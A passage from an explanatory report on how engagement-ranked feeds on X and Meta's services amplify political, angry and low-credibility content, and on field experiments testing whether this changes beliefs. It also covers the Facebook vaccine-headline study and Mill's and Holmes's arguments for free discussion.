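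| Type of post | Share of the chronological feed | Amplification, all accounts | Left-leaning accounts | Right-leaning accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political | 38.0% | +14.2% | +18.1% | +8.7% |
| Right-leaning | 14.9% | +23.3% | +22.3% | +24.5% |
| Left-leaning | 6.5% | −6.1% | −1.4% | −17.0% |
| Polarizing | 14.0% | +32.3% | +36.9% | +25.8% |
| Toxic | 3.9% | +39.2% | +80.3% | −4.0% |

The 6.1% and 1.4% drops in left-leaning posts and the 4.0% drop in toxic posts for right-leaning accounts could easily be due to chance. "Polarizing" here describes posts that set groups against each other in moral terms, which include a good deal of ordinary political argument.

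How much amplification changes a feed also depends on how common the posts were to begin with. Toxic posts have the highest amplification, but they rise only from 3.9% of the feed to about 5.4%. Political posts are amplified much less in relative terms, but they rise from 38% to about 43%, which is a larger change in what a user sees.

Unlike Huszár and colleagues' ratio, this one compares shares of a feed, so extra time spent scrolling does not inflate it. It still combines the effect of reordering posts from followed accounts with the effect of adding posts from strangers. X also influenced the baseline, because each agent chose whom to follow from a page of X's suggestions. The instructions nudged the model to react to at least one post in five, which is probably more often than most people do.

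**News organisations and activists.** Gauthier and colleagues used a browser extension to collect the first 100 posts from each feed for several hundred of their participants. News organisations wrote 26.7% of the posts in the chronological feed and 11.3% in the ranked one, a fall of 58.1% after allowing for differences between users. Political activists' share rose from 21.5% to 27.3%, an increase of 27.4%, and entertainment accounts' share rose from 42.4% to 51.6%. The average post had 13,212 likes in the ranked feed and 2,781 in the chronological one.

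In *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court*, Efstratiou, Duskin and colleagues (2025) found the same pattern when they reanalysed the feeds Milli and colleagues had collected. They matched 188 left-leaning participants with 188 right-leaning ones and counted how many of the 376 saw each account. In the chronological feeds, the ten accounts that reached the most people included *The New York Times*, the Associated Press, CNN, *The Washington Post*, BBC World and Fox News. In the ranked feeds, the top ten contained no newspaper, news agency or broadcaster of that kind, and several partisan commentators had joined it. Elon Musk, who owned the service, led both lists, reaching 94 participants in the chronological feeds and 179 in the ranked ones.

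News organisations lose ground in the ranked feed partly because they post all day, which gives them an advantage in a chronological feed. Still, a user following a disputed event in the ranked feed sees less from organisations whose reporters and editors check stories before publication, and more from people campaigning about the event. This does not measure how much of either feed was true, since some activists are accurate and some newspapers are careless.

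The audits seem to disagree about which political side X amplifies. Ye and colleagues found that X showed left-leaning accounts more posts from left-leaning authors, and right-leaning accounts more from right-leaning ones. Morosini and colleagues found that X amplified right-leaning posts for both groups and left-leaning posts for neither.

The difference in baselines probably explains much of this. Ye and colleagues ran 120 accounts from 2 October to 19 November 2024, in four groups of 30. One group followed left-leaning outlets and Democratic politicians, one followed right-leaning outlets and Republican politicians, one followed a balanced set, and one followed nobody. The accounts never liked or answered anything. The researchers collected more than nine million posts and counted how often each author appeared per 1,000 posts, giving more weight to posts near the top. They then compared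 the partisan groups with the balanced group:

amplification = ((frequency in the partisan group + 1) ÷ (frequency in the balanced group + 1) − 1) × 100%

An author with a weighted frequency of 5 in the left-leaning accounts' feeds and 1 in the balanced accounts' feeds gets a ratio of (5 + 1) ÷ (1 + 1) − 1, or 200%. Adding 1 to each frequency prevents division by zero when an author never appears in the balanced feeds, but it also lowers the result, which would otherwise be 400%. The ratio measures how recommendations change when an account leans one way. Any advantage that X gave an author in every feed, including the balanced ones, would largely cancel out. Morosini and colleagues compared each account's ranked feed with its own chronological feed, which would reveal such an advantage. Ye and colleagues found a sign of one, since the accounts that followed nobody received right-leaning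 recommendations.

A feed can amplify right-leaning accounts without selecting for their politics. Efstratiou and colleagues confirmed that right-leaning accounts gained reach in the ranked feeds of February 2023, but the gain disappeared once they controlled for how agitating an account's posts were, whether Musk had replied to it or reposted it, and whether it had a verification badge. This suggests that the algorithm gave right-leaning accounts more reach because they posted more agitating content and got more attention from Musk. The analysis compared accounts and was not an experiment, so some other difference between them may explain the result.

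Milli and colleagues asked participants whether they wanted to be shown posts like each one they rated. Overall, people slightly preferred the posts chosen by engagement-based ranking to a chronological selection, by 0.06 standard deviations, but for political posts they preferred the chronological selection by 0.18. The political result counts against the defense that engagement-based ranking shows people angry posts because they like them.

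Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, looked for the same mismatch in people's values. In September and October 2024 they recorded the feeds of 715 American X users and asked how much they cared about 19 basic values, such as tradition, caring and security. The researchers trained a language model on human ratings to estimate how strongly each post expressed each value. Their baseline was the posts from the accounts a user followed, and they measured which of those posts the ranked feed favoured.

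The study compared the order in which each user ranked the values with the order in which the algorithm favoured them. A rank correlation of 1 means that the two orders match, and −1 that one reverses the other. Posts from followed accounts matched users' values fairly well (0.30), but what the algorithm amplified correlated slightly negatively with them (−0.15). The mismatch was clear for Democrats (−0.23) and almost absent for Republicans (−0.04), whose figure was slightly positive in a repeat of the study. The algorithm favoured posts that expressed rule-following, security and tradition, and held back posts about caring and dependability.

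**Low-credibility sources.** The evidence is mixed on whether feeds amplify low-credibility sources, which are publishers that independent raters consider unreliable. Ye and colleagues cite one earlier audit that found more low-credibility material in Twitter's ranked feed and another that found higher-quality news there. On Facebook and Instagram, an experiment by Andrew Guess and colleagues during the 2020 American election found that moving people from Meta's ranked feed to a chronological one increased how much they saw from untrustworthy sources. Ranking by predicted reactions therefore does not always help unreliable publishers, particularly when a company adds other rules.

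### Likes in place of replies

Li and Gao propose a way that X's formula could help low-credibility sources without anyone intending it. The score is a weighted sum, so one kind of reaction can replace another at a fixed rate, which they call engagement fungibility. Under the 2023 weights, a post with a 54% chance of a like and no chance of a reply scores 0.27, the same as a post with a 2% chance of a reply and no chance of a like.

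Li and Gao divide reactions into two classes, borrowing psychology's distinction between fast, automatic thinking and slow, effortful thinking. A like or a repost takes one click, and people often repost without reading. A reply or a quote requires someone to read the post and write something about it. If low-credibility posts draw many quick reactions and few considered ones, an additive score lets the quick reactions compensate for the lack of considered ones.

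Li and Gao used a collection of about 40 million X posts on the 2024 American election. They labelled posts as low- or high-credibility according to the websites they linked to, then compared 3,116 low-credibility posts with 6,853 high-credibility posts that had the same total engagement. The low-credibility posts received an average of 1.6 replies and 3.7 reposts from users, and the high-credibility posts received 2.1 replies and 3.2 reposts. Replies made up 33.0% of all replies, reposts and quotes for low-credibility posts, and 46.4% for high-credibility ones.

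The claim about how the formula treats this difference rests on a simulation. Li and Gao rebuilt a simplified version of the 2023 ranking system, with 18 features instead of several thousand, and trained it on the same collection. They ran 2,500 low-credibility and 2,500 high-credibility posts through it, using the additive formula and alternatives that hold back posts unlikely to draw replies or quotes. Under the strictest alternative, low-credibility posts lost about 38 views each relative to high-credibility ones, when a typical post got about 100. Changing the weights had much less effect, and the weights X published in August 2026 made no statistically significant change to the balance between the two kinds of post.

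Li and Gao argue that low-credibility posts get more views on X than they would under a formula that required some prospect of a reply. But in the real data, these posts received on average about a third as many views as high-credibility posts.

The published averages suggest that likes and reposts add little to a post's score. The simulated model gives a low-credibility post an average 24% chance of a reply, 32% of a repost and 49% of a like. With the 2023 weights, the reply adds about 3.2 to the score, and the repost and like together add less than 0.6. For high-credibility posts, the figures are 3.8 and just over 0.5. Low-credibility posts therefore gain about 0.03 from extra reposts and likes but lose about 0.6 from fewer replies. Likes can make up for missing replies, but they offset very little of the loss for the average post in this simulation.

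Those probabilities also look unrealistic. Posts across the collection drew about two likes for every 100 views, so a 49% chance of a like cannot describe an ordinary viewer. The simulation matches several real patterns, including the share of views that goes to low-credibility posts. It is weaker evidence about the size of the effect on a live service, because its model stays fixed while a live service's model learns from new reactions every day.

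### Angry replies

Li and Gao's account also depends on a reply being a sign of thought. Writing one takes more effort than pressing a button, but people also make that effort when they are furious.

In the 24 hours after installing the extension, Epstein and colleagues' participants tended to like and repost posts that expressed values close to their own, with correlations of 0.25 for likes and 0.41 for reposts among Democrats, and 0.22 and 0.28 among Republicans. Replies showed almost no such correlation (−0.07 for Democrats and 0.06 for Republicans). Epstein and colleagues suggest that some people, Democrats especially, reply to confront what they dislike, and that the algorithm responds by showing them more of it. They say this explanation still needs a causal test. The sample is also small. The researchers recorded 961 actions from 149 people, and replies made up 6.8% of engagement,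 which implies only about 65 replies.

Other findings fit the same suspicion. Twitter's ranked feed amplified anger in February 2023, about a month before the company published weights that strongly favoured replies. In Li and Gao's data, the best predictor of reply-heavy engagement was the author's standing, measured by how many users had added the account to a list. Well-known people attract questions and considered objections as well as abuse.

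On the other side, Li and Gao found that posts with angry or disgusted wording drew slightly more reposts relative to replies, though this was the weakest of the nine patterns they report. They also tried three other ways of dividing reactions into quick and slow, and the alternative formulas still penalised low-credibility posts more than high-credibility ones. The result therefore does not depend on exactly how reactions are divided, but it is still an assumption that replies are thoughtful. That assumption matters more for contested claims than for most posts, because people usually dispute a claim by replying to it, so a formula that favours replies may also favour disputes.

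### What people choose to post

Every audit so far treats the supply of posts as fixed, but people who post learn what gets seen. Suppose the engineer's careful explanation of what the plant stored reaches 125 people and the bystander's rumour reaches 500. The engineer may begin the next post with the most alarming possibility.

If many writers adapt in this way, the baseline changes too. Suppose 5% of posts from followed accounts were angry before ranking began and 10% are angry after some years of it, while 15% of posts in the ranked feed are angry today. An audit comparing the ranked feed with today's posts from followed accounts would find 50% amplification. But the amplification is 200% compared with the feed people would have had without ranking.

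Milli and colleagues raise this possibility about their own results, and add that ranking also influences whom people follow, so a single snapshot may understate the long-term effect. Efstratiou and colleagues point to the incentive to post agitating material. Accounts that posted more of it gained reach in the ranked feed, and the company later began paying some users for the attention their posts attracted.

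Neither audit followed writers over time, so the size of the effect is unknown, though it may be modest. Twitter users could already see how often their posts were reposted when the feed was purely chronological, and the stories that Vosoughi, Roy and Aral traced show that false claims spread well there. Writers therefore had reasons to alarm their readers before ranking algorithms added to them. To separate the effect of ranking from these earlier incentives, a study would need to observe the same writers before and after a change in ranking, preferably on a service that introduced the change for some of them first.

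### Labels on sources, disputes over claims

These studies measured anger, partisanship, political leaning, values and types of account. Researchers who measure misinformation usually label the publisher and treat everything it publishes alike. Li and Gao do this partly because new posts have no verdict yet, and partly because researchers have not agreed on a definition of misinformation for individual claims.

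The method leaves out most posts. Only about one in ten posts in the election collection contained a link, and Li and Gao could label 2.2% of all posts in it. Most eyewitness reports, most personal arguments and nearly all replies go unlabelled.

For unsettled claims, the labels can also mislead. A source label on the *BMJ*'s whistleblower account of the Pfizer trial would have described the journal, but not what readers took the story to prove. In early 2020, a scientist who argued on a little-known site that the coronavirus spread through the air might have counted as low-credibility, or more likely had no label at all, while a respected newspaper that repeated the official advice would have counted as reliable. The fact-checkers' verdicts that Vosoughi, Roy and Aral used have the same limit, since a story enters the data only after somebody has judged it.

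Any conclusion about contested claims is therefore an inference from the kinds of posts that appear alongside them. Political disputes attract angry and partisan posts, as well as posts from activists, and X's ranked feed showed more of all three than its chronological feed did. Many contested political claims probably gained reach this way. The inference is much weaker for disputes outside politics and for other services.

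Nothing in the audits suggests that ranking favours claims simply because the evidence is incomplete. Ranking probably increases the reach of an open question that has become a political fight. A question that a few specialists discuss calmly draws few reactions, and could easily reach fewer people in a ranked feed than in a chronological one.

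## Does what the feed shows change what people believe?

People who see a claim more often do not always come to believe it. Some believed it already, some scroll past it, and some read it to argue with it. Comparing heavy users with light users doesn't show how much the feed changes beliefs, because people with strong views choose what they follow. Most of the best evidence therefore comes from field experiments, in which researchers randomly give real users different versions of their own feeds for weeks or months and then survey them.

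### Facebook and Instagram in 2020

Around the 2020 American presidential election, academics and Meta employees ran several such experiments on Facebook and Instagram. The lead academics took no pay from Meta and had the final say over the papers. Michael Wagner, the professor who evaluated the project, called the studies rigorous but said that Meta had set the agenda in ways that affected the researchers' independence (quoted in Iyer 2023, *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*).

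In *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) moved randomly chosen volunteers from the ranked feed to a chronological one for three months. These users spent much less time on Facebook and Instagram. They saw more political posts and more posts from untrustworthy sources, and on Facebook their exposure to uncivil content fell by almost half. Yet they did not differ significantly from the other volunteers in political knowledge, in how polarized their policy views were, or in affective polarization (how much more warmly people feel towards their own party than towards the other).

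*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) tested a different change on 23,377 Facebook users over the same three months. For about half of them, Facebook demoted everything from friends, pages and groups that seemed to share the user's politics. Posts from like-minded sources fell from 143 a day to 92, or from 53.7% of the feed to 36.2%. Posts from sources that Facebook had repeatedly caught spreading misinformation fell from 0.76% to 0.55%.

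After the election, the two groups gave similar answers to eight sets of questions covering political attitudes and belief in false claims. Seven of the eight estimated effects were within 0.03 standard deviations of zero, and the researchers could confidently rule out an effect of 0.12 standard deviations or more on any of them. One reason may be that political posts made up only 6.9% of what the median user saw, and people also learn about politics from television, friends and family. Users also offset part of the change by reacting more often to the like-minded posts they still saw.

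A third experiment, *Reshares on social media amplify political news* (2023), removed every reshared post from some users' Facebook feeds. These users saw less political news, including less from untrustworthy sources, but their beliefs about factual claims did not measurably change. Their knowledge of the news fell by 0.07 standard deviations. Reshares had been bringing them ordinary reporting as well as dubious stories, so removing reshares reduced their exposure to both.

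The most drastic experiment removed the feed altogether. Researchers recruited nearly 20,000 people on Facebook and more than 15,000 on Instagram, and paid about a quarter of them to stay off the service for the six weeks before the election. The rest stayed off for one week. According to *The limited effects of social media use on misperceptions* (Li, Bond and colleagues, 2026), people who left Facebook knew less about current events but were somewhat better at telling true claims from false ones. In an earlier study, people who gave up Facebook for a month in 2018 had less accurate political knowledge afterwards. So Facebook seems to have both informed and misled people, with modest effects each way.

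### Emergency changes during the experiments

While these experiments were running, Meta introduced 63 temporary "break-glass" measures meant to make untrustworthy news less visible in its ranked feed around the election. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, object that Guess and colleagues did not report these measures, although they compared the chronological feed with the ranked one.

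Guess and colleagues found that the share of untrustworthy content was 40.9% lower in Facebook's ranked feed than in the chronological one. In separate data on views of news links from more than a thousand outlets, Bagchi and colleagues found that untrustworthy outlets' share of views fell by about 24% after the election. Suppose the chronological feed contained ten untrustworthy posts per 1,000 and the ranked feed 5.9. If the emergency measures caused the whole 24% fall and lasted throughout the experiment, the ordinary ranked feed would have contained about 7.8 (5.9 ÷ 0.76), which is 22% fewer than the chronological feed instead of 41%.

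This probably overcorrects, because the fall began on 3 November, almost six weeks into the experiment. Nobody outside Meta knows exactly when most of the measures took effect. The ranked feed probably contained less untrustworthy material than the chronological one, but the difference is probably smaller in normal times than the experiment suggests.

The dispute matters more for exposure than for belief. Meta's emergency measures reduced the untrustworthy content in the ranked feed, so the two groups' feeds differed more in how much of it they contained. That should have made any effect of this content on belief easier to detect, but Guess and colleagues found none. The measures are a bigger problem for experiments that removed untrustworthy posts from the ranked feed, because there were fewer left to remove.

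### Switching X's ranking on and off

Gauthier and colleagues ran their experiment on X without the company's help. X lets users choose between a chronological feed and a ranked one, so the researchers could test switching in both directions. Of the 4,965 people who finished, 1,206 had been using the chronological feed and 3,759 the ranked one. The researchers paid each person to use a randomly assigned feed for about seven weeks, so some people in each group switched and the rest kept the feed they had.

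| Result after seven weeks | Stayed on chronological | Switched to ranked | Stayed on ranked | Switched to chronological |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shares Republican policy priorities (average score out of 100) | 37.8 | 42.5 | 43.3 | 44.3 |
| Calls the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| Anti-Zelensky sentiment (Ukraine's president) | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |
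| Follows a conservative account | 8.0% | 11.7% | 9.8% | 10.0% |

People who switched to the ranked feed moved 4.7 points towards Republican priorities, such as inflation, immigration and crime, and 5.5 points towards rejecting the Trump investigations. The 95% confidence intervals, the ranges of effects that fit the data reasonably well, run from 0.7 to 8.7 points and from 0.8 to 10.2, so the true shifts could be very small or almost twice the estimates. Because a study with many questions will produce some differences by chance, Gauthier and colleagues also combined all the questions on policy and current events into one index, which moved 0.12 standard deviations in the conservative direction. Party loyalty and affective polarization did not change.

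Switching the ranked feed off did not reverse these shifts. The group that switched it off was three times as large, so a five-point move back would have been easy to see. Gauthier and colleagues think the shifts lasted partly because people had begun to follow conservative activists, whose posts kept appearing after they returned to the chronological feed. The table fits this explanation, since people who switched to the ranked feed ended up close to those who had used it all along.

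However, the two groups differed from the start. Only about a quarter of participants had been using the chronological feed, and people who turn down a default setting may respond differently from those who accept it. Belén Laspra, a philosopher at the University of Oviedo, makes this point in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026). In the same collection of comments, the journalism professor Ramón Salaverría notes that liberals moved relatively little, while conservatives and independents moved further to the right.

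The experiment measured opinions, such as whether a prosecution is acceptable, which depend partly on facts and partly on values. Its main results do not include a test of whether participants came to believe more false claims.

### Removing untrustworthy sources

A July 2026 study in *Science Advances*, led by Olivier Bergeron-Boutin of the University of California, Berkeley, tested belief in false claims more directly as part of the same 2020 project with Meta. For three months, the researchers removed posts by untrustworthy sources from the feeds of half of nearly 16,000 volunteers. They classed a source as untrustworthy if Meta had given it at least two strikes for posts that outside fact-checkers had rated as misinformation.

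Exposure in the targeted feeds fell by about 70%. Average daily views of all such posts fell by a little over half, according to AdNews' *STUDY* (2026), an article in an Australian trade magazine. Facebook users saw 2.6 a day instead of 5.6, and Instagram users saw 10.6 instead of 22.9. The researchers compared the two groups on ten outcomes, including belief in false claims, the ability to tell true claims from false ones, polarization and trust in the media. They found no significant difference on any outcome, even among the people who had seen the most untrustworthy content, though the estimates for that smaller group are less precise.

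The study also measured how common content from untrustworthy sources was across 231 million American Facebook accounts. It made up 1.1% of what the median user saw, but 23% of users accounted for about 80% of its views. It made up at least 14% of what the most exposed 2.5% of users saw. Most of this exposure came from sources people had chosen to follow, not from recommendations or reshares, so changing recommendations alone would have left most of it in place.

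In UTS's *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026), Marian-Andrei Rizoiu, who studies online misinformation at the University of Technology Sydney, warns against reading too much into the result. The experiment could only remove sources that fact-checkers had flagged twice. Meta's American partners published about 300 fact-checks in January 2020, and software extended these verdicts to about 180 million posts over the year. But a false story from a source that had never been flagged stayed in both groups' feeds. On Facebook, the treatment removed about three of the roughly 250 posts a person viewed each day. The emergency measures had already reduced untrustworthy content in everyone's feed.

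The result therefore shows the effect of removing a few more posts by known offenders, for three months, from the feeds of people who have probably seen such posts for years. It doesn't show what would happen if the company stopped acting against these sources. In April 2025, Meta ended its fact-checking programme in the United States, along with the system of strikes that made the experiment possible. Bergeron-Boutin's team says that exposure to such content could now rise considerably.

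### Following the same people over time

Experiments on one service last a few months at most and change one thing. Li and colleagues instead surveyed the same Americans repeatedly and tracked their use of Facebook, Twitter, YouTube and Instagram on their own devices. One panel, with usable tracking data for 624 people, answered five surveys around the 2020 election. The other, with usable tracking data for 1,010 people, answered seven monthly surveys on COVID-19 from December 2020 to June 2021.

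Before each survey, the researchers selected news stories that had drawn heavy engagement on social media and whose central claim they could classify as true or false. Participants rated short statements of those claims on a six-point scale from "definitely true" to "definitely false". The researchers used the ratings to calculate each person's sensitivity, which measures how well they told true claims from false ones. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The average was about 0.75.

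Li and colleagues' statistical model separates differences between people from changes within one person. If Facebook makes people worse at spotting falsehoods, someone who spends more time there than usual one month should score lower in that month's survey. They found no such decline for any of the four services, even among people who called the service their most important source of news. People who reported using YouTube or Twitter more did slightly better, by about 0.01 for each step in reported use, but this advantage disappeared in the tracking data.

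R. Kelly Garrett, the senior researcher on the study, had found more mixed results using panels from two earlier elections. *Social media's contribution to political misperceptions in U.S. Presidential elections* (Garrett, 2019) found that social media use slightly increased false beliefs about Barack Obama in 2012, most of all among strong partisans, but did not affect beliefs about the Republican candidate. In 2016, it had no overall effect on beliefs about campaign issues.

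Time spent on a service is a crude measure of what people see there. Two people who each spend an hour a day on YouTube may watch very different videos, and the tracking data do not show which posts people saw. The study is also observational, so something else that changed from month to month could hide an effect. Because the researchers chose claims they could mark as true or false, the results provide little evidence about unsettled claims or accurate but misleading ones.

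### Why the results can differ

The experiments on X and on Meta's services conflict less than their headlines suggest. Both found that moving people from a ranked feed to a chronological one had no detectable political effect, and neither found any change in affective polarization. Gauthier and colleagues, who studied X, also moved people from a chronological feed to a ranked one, and found that this did have a political effect. Nearly all of Meta's users already had a ranked feed in 2020, so its experiments mostly tested the effect of taking away something people had long been exposed to. For ethical reasons, Nyhan and colleagues also reduced exposure to like-minded posts rather than increasing it, and they note that increasing it might have had a larger effect.

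Gauthier and colleagues also asked about current news, such as a prosecution that had just begun, where people may still be making up their minds. The Meta experiments focused on partisan feeling and other long-standing attitudes in the last weeks of a presidential campaign, when few people are open to persuasion. Even on X, switching the whole ranked feed on or off did not change partisan feeling. But Gauthier and colleagues cite another independent experiment that did affect how people felt about the other party. It used a browser extension to move posts expressing partisan hostility or anti-democratic attitudes up or down X's ranked feed.

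The services also differ in how much politics they show. Political posts made up 38% of the chronological feeds of the test accounts that Morosini and colleagues ran on X in late 2024, against 6.9% of the median Facebook feed in 2020. The two studies classified posts differently, and the test accounts may have seen unusually many political posts, but a change in ranking can affect more political posts when the feed contains more of them. Walter Quattrociocchi, a computer scientist quoted by Science Media Centre Spain, thinks X's feed moved people to the right because conservative posts drew the most engagement at the time, and that the direction could be different elsewhere.

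Statistical power, the chance that a study will detect an effect of a given size, does not explain why the Meta experiments found no effect and Gauthier and colleagues found one. The Meta experiments could detect effects of about 0.03 standard deviations, so they would have detected one of 0.12. Power does matter for estimating how much social media has changed public opinion as a whole.

Cunningham (2023), analyzing the first Meta experiments, compares that limit of 0.03 standard deviations with the rise of about 1.1 in affective polarization in the United States since 1978. The experiments cut each participant's exposure to political content on Facebook by about 15%, while friends and relatives kept their old feeds, and the surveys came on average only six weeks later. Cunningham guesses that the total effect of social media could be ten or twenty times what such an experiment would measure.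 An effect just too small to detect could then add up to between 0.3 and 0.6 standard deviations, a quarter to a half of the rise.

Cunningham doubts on other grounds that social media was the main cause. Polarization was growing about twenty years before social media existed, it grew fastest between 1996 and 2012 among the groups least likely to be online, and many other countries with the same services saw no similar rise. The factor of ten or twenty is a rough judgement, but it shows why a study can find no detectable effect on one user over a few weeks even if the effect on a country over many years is noticeable.

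Like the audits, the experiments cannot detect changes in what people choose to post, because any extra alarming posts reach both groups. Clementson (2026) argues in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe* that research on individual beliefs misses this gradual change in the information available to everyone.

### Accurate headlines and vaccination

A post that has a small effect on each person can have a large total effect if enough people see it. In a 2024 study in *Science*, Jennifer Allen, Duncan Watts and David Rand used this idea to investigate which Facebook posts had done most to discourage Americans from getting a COVID-19 vaccine in the first three months of 2021. No field experiment existed, so they estimated each story's impact by combining how persuasive it was with how many people saw it.

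MIT Sloan's *Misleading COVID-19 headlines from mainstream sources did more harm on Facebook* (2024) describes randomized survey experiments in which thousands of participants saw headlines from 130 vaccine stories and said whether they intended to be vaccinated. False claims about the vaccine, such as that it contained microchips, lowered intentions by 1.5 percentage points. A separate group rated the headlines on qualities such as plausibility and political leaning. The one quality that reliably predicted a headline's effect was how strongly it suggested that the vaccine harmed people's health, and this held whether or not the headline was true.

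They then used crowd ratings and language-processing software to predict the effect of all 13,206 vaccine-related links that were widely viewed on Facebook in that period. Finally, they combined each prediction with Facebook's count of the link's viewers. CIDRAP's *Study*, a summary from an infectious disease research centre at the University of Minnesota, gives the main figures:

| | Links that fact-checkers flagged as misinformation | Vaccine-sceptical links that nobody flagged |
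|---|---|---|
| Views | 8.7 million (0.3% of 2.7 billion views of vaccine links) | Hundreds of millions |
| Effect of one view | Larger | Smaller |
| Estimated effect per Facebook user | −0.05 percentage points | −2.28 percentage points |

The widely reported figure of 46 times comes from dividing 2.28 by 0.05, which gives 45.6. A rough calculation gives a number close to the 0.05. Facebook had about 233 million American users, so 8.7 million views come to 0.037 views per user. At 1.5 points a view, that is a fall of 0.056 points.

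The larger number came from stories like one in the *Chicago Tribune*, which reported that a healthy doctor had died two weeks after a vaccination and that federal health officials were investigating. The headline was accurate, and the article said that the cause of death was uncertain, but most people who see a link in a feed never open it. The story got 54.9 million views, more than six times as many as all the flagged links together. That is about 0.24 views per user, so if each view lowered vaccination intentions by about 0.2 points, this one story lowered them as much as all the links the fact-checkers had flagged.

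### What a rule against falsehood would miss

On these estimates, removing every flagged story before anyone saw it would have prevented about 2% of the lost intention to vaccinate (0.05 out of 0.05 + 2.28). Also blocking unreliable publishers would have helped only a little more, because domains with low credibility ratings got 5.1% of the views. Watts says in Penn Engineering's *Reexamining Misinformation* that research on misinformation has almost entirely overlooked information that is merely biased.

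Rules against falsehood may still be useful despite the 46-fold gap. Facebook was already demoting posts that fact-checkers had rated false, so the flagged links may have had few views partly because the rule worked. In the survey experiments, a flagged story did more damage per view than an unflagged one, and without the rule more people would probably have seen such stories.

Extending the rule to the other 98% would be much harder to justify. When the *Tribune* published its story, a doctor had died, officials were investigating, and nobody yet knew whether the vaccine was responsible. The story was accurate news about an unsettled claim. If Facebook had demoted it for discouraging vaccination, the same reasoning would have applied to the first accurate report of a real side effect, which people would have good reason to read.

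Rand holds editors partly responsible and says they should ask whether a headline is likely to give readers a false impression, as well as whether it is false. Allen suggests that services review the accounts with the largest followings first. This would have reached the *Tribune* quickly, but the reviewer would still have had to decide what to do about a true headline.

### From survey answers to behaviour

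In an exploratory analysis, Allen, Watts and Rand estimated that as many as 3 million more Americans might have been vaccinated if Facebook users had not seen the vaccine-sceptical content. The estimate is cautious in one respect, because they did not count every lost intention to vaccinate as a lost vaccination. A fall of 2.28 points in intention among 233 million users would be about 5.3 million people.

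A headline's effect in a survey may not carry over to decisions about vaccination. Survey participants read a headline that a researcher has put on the screen and answer a question about vaccines almost at once, whereas a Facebook user may glance at the same headline for half a second and decide about vaccination weeks later, after talking with a doctor. Nyhan and colleagues note that most experiments on the persuasive effects of political content are brief and use simulated posts, and that their effects may fade quickly. The same doubts apply here. Many people would also have heard about the doctor's death on television, so they would have known about it even if Facebook had removed the story.

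*Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, a consensus statement from the American Psychological Association, reviews other experiments in which people read false claims about COVID-19, and concludes that the average effect on their intentions is also small. In one of them, reading five posts of vaccine misinformation slightly reduced the number of people in Britain and the United States who said they would "definitely" accept a vaccine.

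Adding up the effects of individual views can also be misleading when people see many similar posts. In Bergeron-Boutin's experiment, removing three Facebook posts a day for three months prevented the average participant from seeing about 270 posts from untrustworthy sources. If each view had moved a belief by a fifth of a point and the effects had accumulated, the total would have been 54 points, which the researchers could not have missed. The comparison is rough because the posts covered many subjects and were not all false, but it suggests that later posts add much less than the first, or that the effect of each post fades before the next one appears.

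Allen, Watts and Rand's estimate depends less on such accumulation, because it involves a very large number of people with a few views each. An effect of 2.28 percentage points would also be hard to find in a field experiment. If two-thirds of people intend to be vaccinated, the standard deviation of their yes-or-no answers is about 47 points, so the effect is about 0.05 standard deviations. The Meta experiments, some of which had more than 20,000 participants, could detect effects only slightly smaller than that. A survey of thousands of people can therefore barely detect an effect large enough to change the decisions of millions.

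## Does open argument on social media help settle unsettled questions?

If an accurate headline about an open question can put people off a vaccine, a company might reasonably want to keep such questions out of its feed. The main reason to leave them in is that people find out which claims are true by arguing about them in public. John Stuart Mill and Oliver Wendell Holmes made the best-known versions of this argument long before social media, and each made assumptions about who would be listening.

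### Mill on silencing an opinion

The English philosopher John Stuart Mill, in *On Liberty* (1859), asked what people lose when a government or a hostile public silences an opinion. His answer has four steps:

1. The opinion may be true. Those who silence it are sure that it is false, but they can be wrong, so they are treating their own certainty as if it were absolute.
2. It may be false but contain part of the truth. The accepted view is rarely the whole truth, and only a clash of opinions can supply what is missing.
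3. Even if the accepted view is entirely true, people who never hear it challenged will hold it as a prejudice, without knowing the reasons for it.
4. In time they will lose sight of what it means, and repeat it as an empty formula.

Mill himself raised an objection to the first step. Governments levy taxes and fight wars on judgements that may be mistaken, so perhaps they may also ban an opinion they sincerely believe to be harmful. He replied that we may presume an opinion to be true because every attempt to refute it has failed, but not in order to prevent such attempts. On this view, health officials in March 2020 could reasonably act on their best guess about how the coronavirus spread, but they would have had less reason to trust that guess if nobody had been free to challenge it.

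Mill thought that 99 people in 100 could not judge a matter that is not self-evident. He put his hope in people's ability to correct their mistakes through discussion and experience. But facts and arguments cannot change people's minds until someone presents them, and he thought that few facts are clear without comment.

Mill also conceded that free discussion often makes partisans worse, because they reject a truth more violently when an opponent states it. He thought the benefit goes to "the calmer and more disinterested bystander", provided that this person hears both sides. When people hear only one side, he wrote, errors harden into prejudices.

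John Stuart Mill thought the setting of speech mattered. He argued that newspapers should be free to print the opinion that corn dealers starve the poor, but that the law may punish someone who shouts it to an angry mob outside a corn dealer's house.

Even without silencing anybody, a feed can keep Mill's bystander from hearing both sides of an argument. It may show a rumour to one user and the objection to another.

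### Holmes and the market

In *Abrams v. United States* (1919), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the convictions of a group of Russian immigrants for leaflets that attacked American intervention in Russia. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes dissented. He granted that persecution makes sense for people who have no doubt about their premises or their power. But he argued that people who notice how many "fighting faiths" time has overturned have reason to doubt their own, and should therefore prefer free trade in ideas and test a thought by its power "to get itself accepted in the competition of the market". Holmes called this an experiment, and he would have let the government step in when speech threatened immediate and serious harm.

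Holmes used acceptance as the test of truth, so his argument depends more on the listeners than Mill's does. It works if people can compare rival ideas and tend to choose the better one. He did not say how they would do this, or what would happen if many of them never saw the rival ideas. In a feed that ranks posts by engagement, a claim can get the most attention before anyone has compared it with its rivals.

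On the other hand, Holmes set no deadline for the truth to prevail. The faiths he had in mind took years or centuries to fall, so a falsehood that spreads widely for a weekend does not refute him. It still harms people while the argument continues, and in an epidemic that harm may be great.

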